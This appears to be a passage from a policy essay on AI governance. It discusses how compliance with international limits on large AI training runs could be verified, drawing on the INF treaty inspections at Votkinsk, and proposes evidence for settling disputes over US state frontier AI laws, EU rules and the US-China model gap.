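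In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and others concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. They described six largely independent methods, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. But engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology, so a treaty signed now would have to begin with weaker checks.

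Arms control inspectors can work without seeing everything. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years. They watched its gates, measured what came out and could X-ray missile containers, but they did not tour the production lines.

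Inspectors at a data centre would have a similar task, because training and everyday use run on the same chips. They could monitor the power supply, the chips entering and leaving, and the amount of data moving through the cables. Their job would be harder than at Votkinsk, where a missile had to leave the factory on a vehicle. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and an operator could switch a data centre from permitted to banned work in minutes.

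The end of the missile treaty is less encouraging. The inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it later dated the first tests to 2008. Russia denied breaking the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. If an AI violation also took six years to become public, the cheating state could have trained several generations of models by then.

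An agreement limited to very large training runs could therefore work if inspectors had access to data centres and could report suspected violations within weeks, but a ban on research into better algorithms would depend almost entirely on trust.

### How to find out

To help settle the dispute over state laws, industry groups could list every case in which obeying one state's frontier AI law means breaking another's, and developers could report the staff time each law takes. If the list is empty and most of the compliance work overlaps, the differences between state laws are a weak reason to override them. A court ruling on the FTC's theory would show whether federal agencies can displace any of these laws without Congress.

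Once New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, researchers can test whether developers avoid strict markets. They can check whether any large developer withdraws a model from the state or delays its release there, and whether it cites safety duties as the reason. In Europe, they could compare the tests a developer runs on models it sells in the EU with those it runs on models it keeps out. If the tests are the same, the law may have changed the company's practice everywhere, or the company may already have been running those tests. Its records from before August 2025, when the EU's duties began, would help researchers tell which.

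Governments can judge how a rule affects the race with China by comparing the gap between the best American and Chinese models before and after the rule takes effect. The gap also changes for other reasons, such as chip supplies, so a single result would prove little. But if the gap stayed the same through several reviews and pauses, opponents of short delays could no longer rely on the argument that delays help China catch up.

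Governments could test verification before they sign an agreement. Over a year, one country could hide undeclared training runs in its data centres while inspectors from a friendly country try to find them. If the inspectors found nine out of ten runs within a month, a limit on large training runs would look realistic. If they usually found the runs only after the models were finished, negotiators should set aside such limits for now and concentrate on agreements that states have little reason to break, such as common tests and incident warnings.
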